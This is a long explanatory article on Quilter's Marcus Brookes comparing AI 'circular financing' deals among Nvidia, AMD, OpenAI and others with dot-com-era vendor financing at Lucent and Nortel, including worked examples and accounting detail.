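# Marcus Brookes of Quilter on AI circular financing and the dot-com bubble, October 2026

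## What Brookes said, and the background to it

Marcus Brookes is chief investment officer at Quilter, a British wealth manager. On Thursday 1 October 2026 he spoke about the valuation of the world's share markets at PA360 North, a one-day conference for financial advisers in Warrington, in north-west England. The trade paper Professional Adviser, which runs the conference, published an account of the talk by the journalist Sophia Panayi on Monday 5 October, *AI 'circular financing' raises dot-com bubble concerns* (2026). The headline refers to the worry that AI companies are paying for one another's purchases. A chip maker invests in an AI developer, the developer buys chips with the money, and investors then read the sale as a sign of demand. Telecoms and internet companies made similar arrangements in the late 1990s, shortly before their shares collapsed.

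Little of what Brookes said is publicly available. Panayi's article is free to read only up to the middle of his first quotation, which begins "AI is very much the heart of what" and which she introduces as part of his explanation of current valuations. A one-sentence summary above it lists his subjects as global market valuations, the risks of "AI-driven concentration" and the importance of diversification. Circular financing and the dot-com bubble appear only in the headline, but Brookes's name is in the line underneath, so it is fair to infer that he drew the comparison himself. The free text doesn't show how strongly he made it, and it includes no deal or figure from him and no verdict on whether AI shares are in a bubble. The article's subject tags include Nvidia, OpenAI, Japan and emerging markets, which suggests that these came up but doesn't indicate his opinion of them.

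Professional Adviser's *2026 Programme* (2026) for the conference lists his session as "Investing in a new world order". The description mentions record highs in share markets, a surge and retreat in gold, and continuing questions about the durability of the "so called" AI bubble. Brookes was to ask whether traditional investment principles still worked, and to explain how to keep to a disciplined long-term approach when events are unpredictable. This is only a plan for the talk, and the programme is still marked provisional, but it broadly fits the summary. Both suggest a session about how to run a portfolio, with the AI deals as one of the hazards. Earlier the same morning, the head of multi-asset investments at Rathbones, another British investment house, was due to discuss who gains and who is at risk from the building of AI infrastructure.

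Concentration, the second subject in Panayi's summary, means that a few companies make up a large part of a share index. Fortune (2025) put the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) at a third of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so anyone with a fund that tracks the index has about a third of that money in seven companies. Circular financing makes the problem worse because it ties together companies that an investor might otherwise count as separate bets. If an AI developer cannot pay its bills, a supplier that invested in it loses both a customer and part of its investment.

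### Brookes and Quilter

Brookes has spent more than twenty years running multi-manager funds, which invest in funds run by other firms. His speaker profile, Professional Adviser's *Marcus Brookes, Quilter*, gives his full title as chief investment officer and managing director of Quilter Investors, the group's fund management arm. He joined in December 2021 from Schroders Personal Wealth, where he had held the same post. In Michael Nelson's *The Big Interview* (2026), Brookes traces his interest in markets to a Hong Kong property investment that an acquaintance talked his father into in the mid-1980s. It fell to almost nothing within six months, and Brookes wanted to find out why.

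Alex Sebastian (2026) reported on 21 October, in *Quilter books £8.9bn core net inflow as assets hit £160bn*, that Quilter's assets had reached £160 billion by the third quarter of 2026. That total overstates how much money follows the views of Quilter's investment staff. Of the £157.4 billion in Quilter's *2026 Half Year Results Statement* (2026), £117.9 billion was on the group's platform. Advisers use this online service to hold and administer their clients' investments, which can be in any company's funds.

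A chief investment officer's decisions reach the public more directly through a managed portfolio service. An adviser who does not want to choose individual funds can put a client into a ready-made portfolio that matches the client's appetite for risk, and the investment house chooses and changes the holdings. Quilter's version, WealthSelect, is the largest in the United Kingdom. It held £29.3 billion at the end of June, and Professional Adviser's *Quilter's WealthSelect MPS exceeds £30bn in FUM* (2026), published three weeks after the Warrington talk, reported that it had passed £30 billion. A decision to hold less in American technology shares therefore affects thousands of savers, most of whom will never hear the reasoning.

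Advisers also pass on what they hear. Professional Adviser invites financial advisers, paraplanners (who prepare the research and reports behind the advice), compliance managers and heads of investment to its *PA360 Conference North*, and offers to teach them to build portfolios that will "keep clients invested through market volatility". They have to answer when a client asks whether to sell before the AI bubble bursts. They are also Quilter's customers. Quilter sells mixed portfolios, so the case for diversification suits its business as well as its clients, though the case may still be right.

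The fullest account of Brookes's thinking earlier in the year is Boring Money's *What Should Investors Do in Volatile Markets?* (2026), the consumer investment site's write-up of a webinar on 21 April. According to the site's summary, Brookes did not give a yes-or-no answer when a reader asked whether AI and technology shares were in a bubble and could crash. He pointed out that technology shares had fallen from their 2025 highs, and he wanted investors to judge the companies in the sector separately. He thought companies that own valuable data stood to gain from AI, while sellers of subscription software such as Workday and Adobe were under threat from it. He also expected the stock market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to bring between £1 trillion and £3 trillion of new shares to market, and told investors to be ready if they wanted to take part.

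Brookes said Quilter had been underweight in American shares for a couple of years, meaning that it held less of them than their share of the market, because of the price of technology stocks. By April it was moving towards neutral, and he was positive about the outlook for the rest of the year. He had therefore been adding to American shares in the spring before he raised the dot-com comparison in October, which makes it hard to describe him as a consistent pessimist about AI. His position may have changed in between, as technology shares sold off in July.

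### The terms

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer through an investment, loan or guarantee, and the customer spends money with that supplier. A hypothetical example shows why this troubles investors. A chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. Ignoring tax and overheads, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before and a stake in the developer.

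The chip maker has bought that stake cheaply if the developer prospers. If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off the stake, and its overall loss is the $3 billion it spent on manufacturing. Its shareholders can lose much more. If the market values the chip maker at 25 times its yearly profit, $7 billion of profit supports $175 billion of share value for as long as investors expect the profit to recur. The sales that produce this profit may stop when the funding stops.

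Vendor financing is the older and broader term for a seller lending to its buyers, or investing in them, so that they can buy its products. Most of it is unremarkable, as when car makers lend to drivers. It becomes dangerous when the buyers have no other way to pay and the seller's growth depends on them. Montgomery Investment Management's *The artificial intelligence web of deals* gives the standard example from the 1990s. Cisco lent money to start-ups that used it to buy Cisco's routers, the equipment that directs internet traffic, and the demand disappeared when the bubble burst. This can happen without deceit if the lender misjudges whether its customers will ever earn enough to repay.

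Round-tripping is passing money out and back between firms to create sales with no economic purpose, and it can be fraud. Montgomery Investment Management gives the example of WorldCom and Global Crossing, telecoms companies that traded network capacity in circular swaps. Both sides of such a swap can record revenue without gaining a paying user. Circular financing is not round-tripping if the customer wants the goods and uses them. An AI developer that trains and sells models on the chips it has bought is putting them to real use, regardless of who paid for them. This distinction is often overlooked. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* says that in the circular arrangements of the late 1990s, vendors and clients propped up each other's share prices "without generating any real value". That is true of capacity swaps but too sweeping for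 loans that pay for working equipment.

The dot-com bubble was the rise of internet and telecoms shares in the late 1990s and their collapse from March 2000 to October 2002. According to Deutsche Bank figures reported by Fortune, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, more than tripled in under eighteen months to its peak and then lost 75% of its value. An index that rises from 100 to 300 and then loses 75% ends at 75, so even people who had bought well before the peak lost money if they held on.

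### What his colleagues had written

Quilter's portfolio managers publicly debated the dot-com comparison a year before Brookes spoke in Warrington. Their two articles express their own opinions, and nothing links Brookes to either article.

Ian Jensen-Humphreys wrote *Are we in a bubble?* on 10 October 2025, the week the Bank of England warned of a possible sharp fall in markets. World share prices had risen by more than 25% in six months. He presented the case for and against a bubble. As evidence for one, he cited the price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly profit per share) of large American companies, which stood at 28.9, against a thirty-year average of 20.6. The ratio had peaked at 31.6 in the dot-com bubble and exceeded that only in the rally after the Covid pandemic, when it reached 33.6. Private investors were also borrowing to buy shares and buying options that magnify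 gains and losses. He took both as a clear warning of excessive speculation.

He called vendor financing a "key red flag". He said that Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI systems run on, and other suppliers were lending clients money to buy their products. The suppliers would say that they were helping a young market get started. Jensen-Humphreys asked whether the demand would exist without the loans, and said the practice was reminiscent of the late 1990s. Professional Adviser's headline is about the same point, which someone at Quilter had made almost exactly a year earlier.

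The case against a bubble rested on profits. Nvidia's share price had risen more than thirteenfold since October 2022, but its earnings per share had grown by over 1,000% in the same period, so profit growth accounts for most of the increase. Jensen-Humphreys saw a weaker version of the same pattern across the technology sector. Companies had also paid for most of their AI investment with cash from their existing businesses. If the spending was wasted, their shareholders would bear the loss, and fewer unpaid debts would spread it to lenders, as unpaid mortgages did in 2008. But he said a large increase in borrowing to pay for the investment would be a further red flag.

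His two cases overlap because the earnings that make today's prices look reasonable come partly from chip sales, and vendor financing puts some of those sales in doubt. This barely weakens the earnings argument if a supplier has funded only a small share of its own orders, but the argument gets weaker as that share grows.

CJ Cowan, another portfolio manager at the firm, took up the earnings argument five weeks later in Quilter's *Navigating market anxiety and the AI narrative* (2025). He credited Jensen-Humphreys with the view that delivered profits meant this was not a classic bubble, a rather firmer claim than the original article made. Cowan objected that those profits come from speculative spending by other companies. Alphabet and Meta buy the chips, betting that AI will cut their costs and bring in new revenue. He suggested that the speculation had moved from shareholders to the companies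 themselves. He still thought real earnings were a definite improvement on the dot-com years.

This objection does not depend on circular financing. Nvidia's profits would fall if Alphabet and Meta lost confidence in their AI investments, even if they had paid for every chip with their own money. Circular financing adds a second weakness because some customers could not have invested without their supplier's help.

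Cowan also argued that widespread predictions of a crash suggest the end is not near, because bubbles usually burst after the last sceptic has bought and nobody is left to buy. But he noted that large sums were still flowing into the biggest American technology companies despite the warnings. If some of that money came from reluctant buyers who could not bear to miss the gains, it might take little to turn them into sellers. This second reading seems at least as good as the first, since what people say about a bubble is poor evidence of what they own. Cowan recommended not chasing the rally and keeping each position small enough that a portfolio had several ways to do well.

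By the following summer, the argument inside the group had shifted from profits to revenue. In Quilter's *Five point checklist for investors to counteract AI bubble narrative* (2026), Ben Barringer responded to the July sell-off. He was head of technology research at Quilter Cheviot, the part of the group that manages individual clients' portfolios. He thought the AI trade was maturing. The Magnificent Seven's share prices had changed little since January, and the gains had gone to makers of memory chips, chip-making machinery and power chips. Technology shares cost about 20% more, relative to profits, than the American market as a whole, but he thought their growth justified the premium. Their valuations were also well below those of March 2000.

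Barringer's best evidence was that the spending had begun to bring in money. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had just reported what he called stellar growth in their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. Use of AI at work had risen so fast that some employers were capping it to control costs. This answers part of Cowan's objection. It does less to answer the worry about circular financing, because all three companies have invested in AI developers that rent their computers and so provide some of the cloud revenue.

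## AI deals in which suppliers fund their customers

There is no public record of Brookes naming a particular deal, but Nvidia and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), two of the companies tagged in Professional Adviser's account, are parties to the best-known arrangement of this sort. Critics call deals "circular" even when they work in different ways. A supplier may buy shares in its customer, give the customer shares in itself, guarantee the customer's rent, or promise to buy whatever the customer cannot sell. The headline amount is a poor guide to what the supplier pays, because some of the largest sums were never binding and others depend on events years away.

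### A worked example

The hypothetical chip maker again invests $10 billion in an AI company and gets it all back in orders, but this time the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Its gross profit (sales minus the cost of making the goods) is $7.5 billion, so it loses $2.5 billion overall if the stake becomes worthless. A 75% gross margin is realistic, since Nvidia reported 74.8% for the three months to 25 October 2026.

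Shareholders see $7.5 billion of profit in the year of the sale, but they may not learn whether the stake was worth buying until years later, when the AI company succeeds or fails.

Now suppose the customer buys $40 billion of chips and gets $30 billion of the price from other investors, lenders or its own sales. The supplier has funded the other $10 billion, a quarter of the sales. The chips cost $10 billion to make, so the gross profit is $30 billion. Even if its stake in the customer becomes worthless, the supplier ends up $20 billion ahead. Leaving aside tax and overheads, it loses money on the deal only if the share of sales it funded is larger than its gross margin. A supplier with a 75% margin would have to fund more than three-quarters of a customer's purchases to lose money.

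The share of sales funded by the supplier is the figure to look for in real deals, though it can understate or overstate how much of the sales depends on that funding. Far more than a quarter depends on it if the supplier's money persuades banks to lend the rest, but none does if the customer would have raised the whole sum elsewhere.

### Equity alongside purchases

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Lichtenberg, 2025). The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would invest in stages as each gigawatt came into service, an average of $10 billion per gigawatt.

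According to *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* (Peddie, 2026), Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that each generation of equipment at a planned OpenAI site in Ohio could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. If she meant the site's first 4.25 gigawatts, that would be roughly $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. An investment of $10 billion per gigawatt would have funded roughly 21% to 28% of that, close to the quarter in the worked example.

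The letter of intent never became a contract. Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its results for the quarter to October 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported in December that Kress had told an investor conference there was still no definitive agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026) reported that on 1 February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described the $100 billion as an invitation from OpenAI and said Nvidia would "invest one step at a time". A month later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported him saying that the full sum was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI was planning to list its shares.

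Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia was close to investing a smaller amount instead, $30 billion, in a funding round of more than $100 billion. The round valued OpenAI at about $730 billion before the new money, so that would buy Nvidia less than 4% of the company. At Kress's prices, $30 billion would pay for less than one gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

Nvidia probably paid for its OpenAI investment in instalments. Nvidia (2026) reported adding a net $17.9 billion to its privately held shares in the three months to 26 April, which is too little to include the whole investment. It added another $13.1 billion in the following three months. These totals cover all its private investments, so they do not show how much OpenAI had received by July.

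Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar arrangement with Nvidia and Microsoft. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia noted that its systems would power Claude on Azure, so some of its investment can return to it through Microsoft. Microsoft's investment could fund at most a sixth of Anthropic's purchases, and the two investments together at most half. Nvidia still held a stake in October 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

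In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, in a funding round that Nvidia joined. OpenAI in turn expanded its contract for Amazon's cloud services by $100 billion over eight years, so Amazon could fund up to half of the increase.

### Customers paid in the supplier's shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered its customers a stake in AMD instead of buying a stake in them. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several product generations. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The right to buy takes effect in stages, starting when OpenAI has deployed its first gigawatt.

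Meta received a warrant of the same size at the same price in February 2026, also tied to buying 6 gigawatts of chips. According to Boardroom Alpha's copy of AMD's filing, the first shares vest when AMD has shipped one gigawatt, and the last only when Meta has bought all six. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, which rise to $600 for the final batch. Meta has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can claim any batch.

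Such a warrant is in effect a rebate whose value depends on the stock market. At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. On its call about the deal, AMD (2026) forecast revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from Meta, so Meta could recover a large part of what it pays. AMD would spend no cash, but its other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, though they would presumably benefit from the $600 share price.

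These warrants don't help a customer pay for its first order, because it must pay for a gigawatt of chips before any shares vest. The deals can become circular later if investors treat the orders as proof of demand and bid up AMD's shares, which increases the customer's reward for placing further orders. OpenAI could then sell its shares to pay for more chips. Meta has less need to do so because it has a large advertising business.

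Both deals were at an early stage in late 2026. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) listed OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies deploying Helios, its new rack-sized AI system. AMD expected the first revenue from its 6-gigawatt deal with Meta in the second half of the year. Most of the shares under either warrant are therefore probably years from vesting.

### Guarantees and promises to buy

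Nvidia will pay nothing on its largest commitment to a customer in 2026 unless the customer defaults. SB Energy, a developer part-owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, is to build a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for twenty years. On 17 August Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support OpenAI's credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Two days earlier, Dina (2026) had reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that the planned support had fallen from $250 billion to under $120 billion. The final limit was $105 billion.

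Under the terms in Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026), the guarantees cover defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments. They take effect in nine phases as the leases begin, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays the rent and ends if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The $105 billion is therefore the most Nvidia could owe, and the guarantees had not taken effect by the end of 2026.

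None of this money would buy chips, so OpenAI or its backers must still find the $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment. Nvidia contributes its creditworthiness, so the landlord and its lenders can pursue Nvidia if OpenAI stops paying. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the landlord, SB Energy, in which OpenAI already held shares. Nvidia will then own part of both companies, guarantee some of the rent OpenAI pays SB Energy, and sell the equipment that fills the buildings.

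Nvidia gives similar help to neoclouds, the newer and smaller companies that rent out AI computing. The best known, CoreWeave, fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 Nvidia promised that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026, when the two companies announced plans for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres.

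Between late April and late July 2026, Nvidia extended the promise to buy capacity to other companies. Under the new model, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to renting computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The cloud company can stop serving Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone who pays more. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers take up the capacity, and Nvidia receives part of the revenue from those customers if the arrangement meets certain criteria.

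Nvidia guarantees the cloud company a minimum income from the machines Nvidia sold it. Nvidia pays little if demand for AI is strong, but if demand is weak, it must pay for computing that nobody else wants, when its chip sales would probably be falling too. These commitments reached $36 billion by 26 July, within a quarter of the arrangement's introduction. By comparison, Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter to all customers outside the largest cloud companies were $40.3 billion. The first payments under the commitments are due in the financial year that begins in early 2027.

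Nvidia's other support is smaller or less direct. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of cloud companies' rent in return for warrants, and the companies set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases worth $20 billion that it intends to pass on to others, but it will owe the rent if nobody takes them.

Nvidia says these customers have plenty of demand but poor access to credit. In its July report, it describes AI clouds and model makers as companies that "currently lack the ability to secure long-term infrastructure contracts". This partly answers the question Jensen-Humphreys of Quilter asked in 2025, whether the demand would exist without the suppliers' loans. By Nvidia's account, people want the computing, but some orders would be smaller or later without its help.

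Suppliers also extend credit when they let customers pay later. Nvidia usually expects payment soon after delivery, but it has given some creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in August that the average time to pay had risen from 45 days to 60. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of July, up from $38 billion in January. Some of the increase may simply be because Nvidia made more of its deliveries late in the quarter.

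In October The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for the companies that extend its market beyond the technology giants. Parekh divides the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of four items in Nvidia's July report: the Ohio guarantees, the smaller rent guarantees, the promises to rent computing and the leases that Nvidia hopes to pass on. The Ohio guarantees are for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud, and without them the total is about $67 billion.

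Tunguz counted an even larger total in August, $581 billion of commitments and investments, but this includes Nvidia's supply commitments, which the company put at $279 billion. Nvidia owes that money to the companies that make its memory chips and other components, so the commitments are a large bet on future sales but do not fund any customer.

In August, Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements intended to raise more than $500 billion in outside money over time for AI infrastructure. Peddie names BlackRock and Goldman Sachs among the six financial firms involved. The firms would assess and fund each project independently, and Nvidia might guarantee part of the equipment's value at the end of a loan. Only that guarantee would count as supplier finance, and the agreements may not lead to any funding.

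### Plain long-term contracts

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle has to build and equip the data centres, and OpenAI pays as it receives the computing. The contract often appears in diagrams of circular deals, mainly because of its size, but it is not circular by itself because Oracle does not provide the money OpenAI will pay with.

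The contract can still form part of a longer circle, because Oracle buys chips from Nvidia and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI. But Nvidia's $30 billion is only a tenth of the contract. Even if OpenAI passed all of it to Oracle, it would have to find $270 billion elsewhere. Whether it can is a serious question, and would be just as serious without Nvidia's investment.

Amazon's purchases from Nvidia are even more clearly not circular. Peddie reports that Amazon's cloud business plans to install another 2 million Nvidia processors in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia expects its largest cloud customers to keep securing their own sites and power without its help. Listing such orders with the Ohio guarantees will exaggerate how much of the industry's spending is circular.

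### How companies account for the sales and stakes

Under American accounting rules, a supplier generally records a sale when it hands over the goods, wherever the buyer's money came from. It records its investment in the buyer separately, as an exchange of cash for shares, and reports a loss on it only if the shares lose value. The chip maker in the worked example can therefore report a large profit while its cash falls.

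If a supplier pays its customer more than something is worth, accounting rules treat the excess as a discount, which the supplier must subtract from its revenue. They also treat a warrant given in return for orders as a discount, so AMD will report less revenue from OpenAI and Meta than the two companies pay for its chips. But the rules fix the warrant's value on the day of the grant. If AMD's shares later reach $600, the customers will receive far more than AMD ever deducts.

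Suppliers can also profit from their stakes in customers. Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments on 26 July 2026. It records privately held shares at cost, less any lasting loss of value, and revalues them when another transaction sets a new price. It values publicly traded shares at the market price. Nvidia reports the gains as other income, so they count towards net profit but not sales or operating profit. In the six months to July, unrealised gains on publicly traded holdings came to $12.5 billion before tax, compared with operating profit of about $117 billion.

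Nvidia's investments can also create a second circle, because when it joins a new funding round at a higher price, the round may raise the reported value of shares it already owns. Other investors in the round also have to accept the price, which limits the scope for abuse. Operating profit is still a safer measure of Nvidia's business than net profit while its portfolio is growing this fast.

Guarantees hardly show up in the accounts. Nvidia treats its $3.5 billion of rent guarantees for cloud companies as derivatives and considers their current value insignificant. The Ohio guarantees, signed after the end of the quarter, appear only in the notes and commentary. A low value is reasonable while default looks unlikely, but the guarantees' value would rise quickly in a slump.

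### How much of the spending suppliers fund

The table sorts the main deals by kind and shows the most that the supplier's support could pay for.

| Deal | Kind | Largest possible funded share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 plan (abandoned) | Equity for purchases | 21–28% of Nvidia's sales |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Equity for purchases | One-sixth, or half with Nvidia's investment |
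| Amazon and OpenAI | Equity for purchases | Half of the added contract |
| AMD with OpenAI and Meta | Customer paid in supplier's shares | None at first; later depends on AMD's share price |
| Nvidia and OpenAI's Ohio leases | Supplier guarantee | None unless OpenAI defaults |
| Nvidia and cloud companies | Promise to buy capacity | Depends on how much capacity goes unsold |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Plain long-term contract | None |

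The total cash Nvidia spends on shares and other equity gives a rough idea of the scale of these deals. It spent $42.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion of revenue, up from $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of revenue, in the same months of 2025. Jensen-Humphreys published his warning about vendor financing in October 2025, when the practice was still small relative to Nvidia's sales.

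The true funded share is probably below 24%, because some of the money will have gone to companies that buy little from Nvidia, and its customers also spend on staff, buildings and electricity. But the 24% leaves out guarantees and promises to buy capacity, which help customers borrow from others. Nvidia has committed to a further $25 billion of equity investments, subject to conditions, with $18 billion due by the end of January 2027.

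The average hides a large difference between customers. Just over half of Nvidia's revenue in those six months, $91.8 billion, came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Its other data-centre customers bought $72.5 billion of products. If they had received all of Nvidia's $42.4 billion, it would have equalled 58% of their purchases. That estimate is too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, and some of the money returns to Nvidia through them. But it suggests that Nvidia's newer markets rely on its support much more than its established ones.

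Nvidia seems to have become more cautious in the autumn. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reported tighter financing terms and put neoclouds and AI labs at 44.1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October, down from 45.3% in the previous quarter. The earlier percentage matches Nvidia's entire category of non-hyperscaler customers, which also includes industrial companies and governments, so neoclouds and labs alone must have a lower share. Sales to the category still rose from $40.3 billion to $47.5 billion. Either most of these customers could manage without the easier terms, or the tightening had not yet affected existing orders.

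## The case that the deals repeat the dot-com bubble

People who compare the AI deals with the dot-com bubble argue that a supplier can fund its own customers, mistake their orders for independent demand and expand to meet them. If investors then stop funding those customers, the supplier loses both the orders and the money it invested in them. Professional Adviser connects Brookes with the comparison only in a headline, so the detailed argument has to come from others.

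Charles Stanley's *Is AI a financial bubble*, from another British wealth manager, describes money flowing in a loop among Nvidia, OpenAI, CoreWeave and Oracle. It likens this to the vendor financing of the dot-com years, "where companies bought each other's services to inflate growth metrics". Ben Preston of the investment firm Orbis, whom Mckay quotes on the Boring Money site, calls the flows between OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle an "infinite money glitch". More broadly, he worries that companies build too much because managers want to grow and investors keep giving them money. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Boom May Be Sowing Seeds of Another Financial Crisis* (2026) puts AI investment at more than $10 trillion if all current plans go ahead, and counts Nvidia's guarantees among the sources of money.

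Charles Stanley's description combines three practices that worked differently. Equipment makers lent to the telecoms carriers that bought from them, carriers swapped network capacity with one another, and internet start-ups bought one another's advertising. The lending most resembles what Nvidia does.

### Equipment makers that lent to their customers

After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, new American carriers rushed to build networks. A carrier with few subscribers could not pay for equipment out of income, so it raised money from investors and borrowed from its supplier, up to a limit. The carrier drew on the loan as it ordered equipment, and the supplier recorded a sale on delivery. The supplier then kept the loan or sold it to a bank. The carrier expected to repay the loan once the network had enough users.

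In *Vendor finance*, Peterson counted industrial companies among the most reckless lenders of the boom and said Nortel, Alcatel, Lucent and Siemens offered generous terms. Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, was the world's biggest telecoms equipment company in 1999. It had revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees that year, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*.

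Competition pushed suppliers into lending. Redfield (2001), in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, quotes Lucent's warning to investors that it was "often required to provide or arrange for long-term financing" before it could bid for a contract. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), Lucent's sales staff also ignored warnings about customers' credit and offered enough financing to close each deal, because Wall Street liked double-digit growth. The finance department had no power to restrain them.

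The table shows how much credit three equipment makers had promised. The commitments for Lucent and Nortel come from their annual filings, Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001) and Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K*. Cisco's come from Tunguz (2025), who compared the telecoms lenders with Nvidia. Lucent's sales are also from Tunguz, Nortel's are from CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*, and Cisco's are from its annual report (2001).

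| Supplier | Credit promised to customers | Yearly sales | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2000 | $8.1 billion | $33.6 billion | 24% |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $5.2 billion | $28 billion | 18% |
| Cisco, 2001 | $2.4 billion | $22.3 billion | 11% |

Customers had used only part of this credit. Lucent had lent or guaranteed $2.0 billion, about 6% of a year's sales, and Nortel had $1.1 billion outstanding after provisions, about 4%. These percentages understate vendor finance because Nortel, for one, regularly passed its loans on to other lenders. Even so, vendor finance paid for a fairly small part of the equipment makers' sales.

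Suppliers expected to lose most of the money customers still owed them. By September 2001 Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion it had lent or guaranteed. A year later it held $950 million of reserves against the remaining $1.1 billion, according to Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Nortel's provisions at the end of 2001 covered about two-thirds of its outstanding loans. Losses on individual customers could be worse. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a small carrier. NETtel went bankrupt, and the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

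A sale can lose money even at a high profit margin if the supplier lends more than the price of the equipment. Nortel's financing sometimes also covered installation, other companies' products and the customer's running costs.

### Capacity swaps and internet advertising

In a capacity swap, which involved no loan, two carriers sold each other the right to use some of their spare fibre for perhaps twenty years. Suppose Global Crossing, which had laid long-distance and undersea cables, and the American carrier Qwest sold each other $100 million of capacity. The payments cancel out. If each company books its sale at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over twenty years, each reports $100 million of revenue in the first year and only $5 million of cost.

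Qwest booked the revenue from many such sales immediately. Global Crossing spread the revenue over the life of the contracts in its formal accounts but promoted a measure called "cash revenue" that counted the money immediately. Some swaps gave carriers routes they needed, so it was hard for outsiders to identify those meant mainly to meet a quarterly target.

Internet start-ups did something similar with advertising. Two websites could each buy $1 million of space from the other, and both would report $1 million more revenue and $1 million more marketing expense. The swap did not change either company's profit or loss, but investors valued many start-ups on revenue because they had no profits. In early 2000 American accounting rule-makers restricted the practice by letting a company count bartered advertising as revenue only if it had recently sold similar space for cash.

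Start-ups also spent cash, much of it from selling shares, on advertising on portals such as Yahoo. The portals' growth encouraged investors to fund more start-ups, which bought more advertising. After the funding ended, Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.1 billion in 2000 to about $720 million in 2001.

### Lawful lending and accounting fraud

Lending to a customer was legal, and so was swapping capacity that both sides wanted. The frauds concerned how companies recorded sales. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2004), alleged that Lucent had improperly recognised $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. According to the SEC, staff had given customers undisclosed side agreements and credits in at least ten transactions, so Lucent should have recorded the revenue later or not at all. One of the sales was $125 million of software for Winstar, a carrier that Lucent was financing.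 Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid $25 million for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

The SEC also alleged that Nortel had moved more than $1 billion of revenue into 2000 by recording sales of equipment that was still in storage. In 2004 the SEC charged Qwest with fraudulently recognising more than $3.8 billion in revenue, some of it from capacity sales, and Qwest paid $250 million to settle.

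Tunguz argues that "Nvidia isn't Lucent" partly because there is no evidence of manipulation at Nvidia. That difference is real, but it should not reassure investors much, because the disputed revenue was about 3% of Lucent's sales in 2000. Without it, Lucent would still have had more than $32 billion of sales, $8.1 billion of credit commitments and customers who could not repay. Critics can therefore compare AI with Lucent without alleging fraud, and they weaken their case when they hint at it.

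### How the collapse spread

According to Tunguz, new carriers had billions of dollars of funding available in January 2001 and none by April. They had built too much, with nearly identical business plans, and 47 of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

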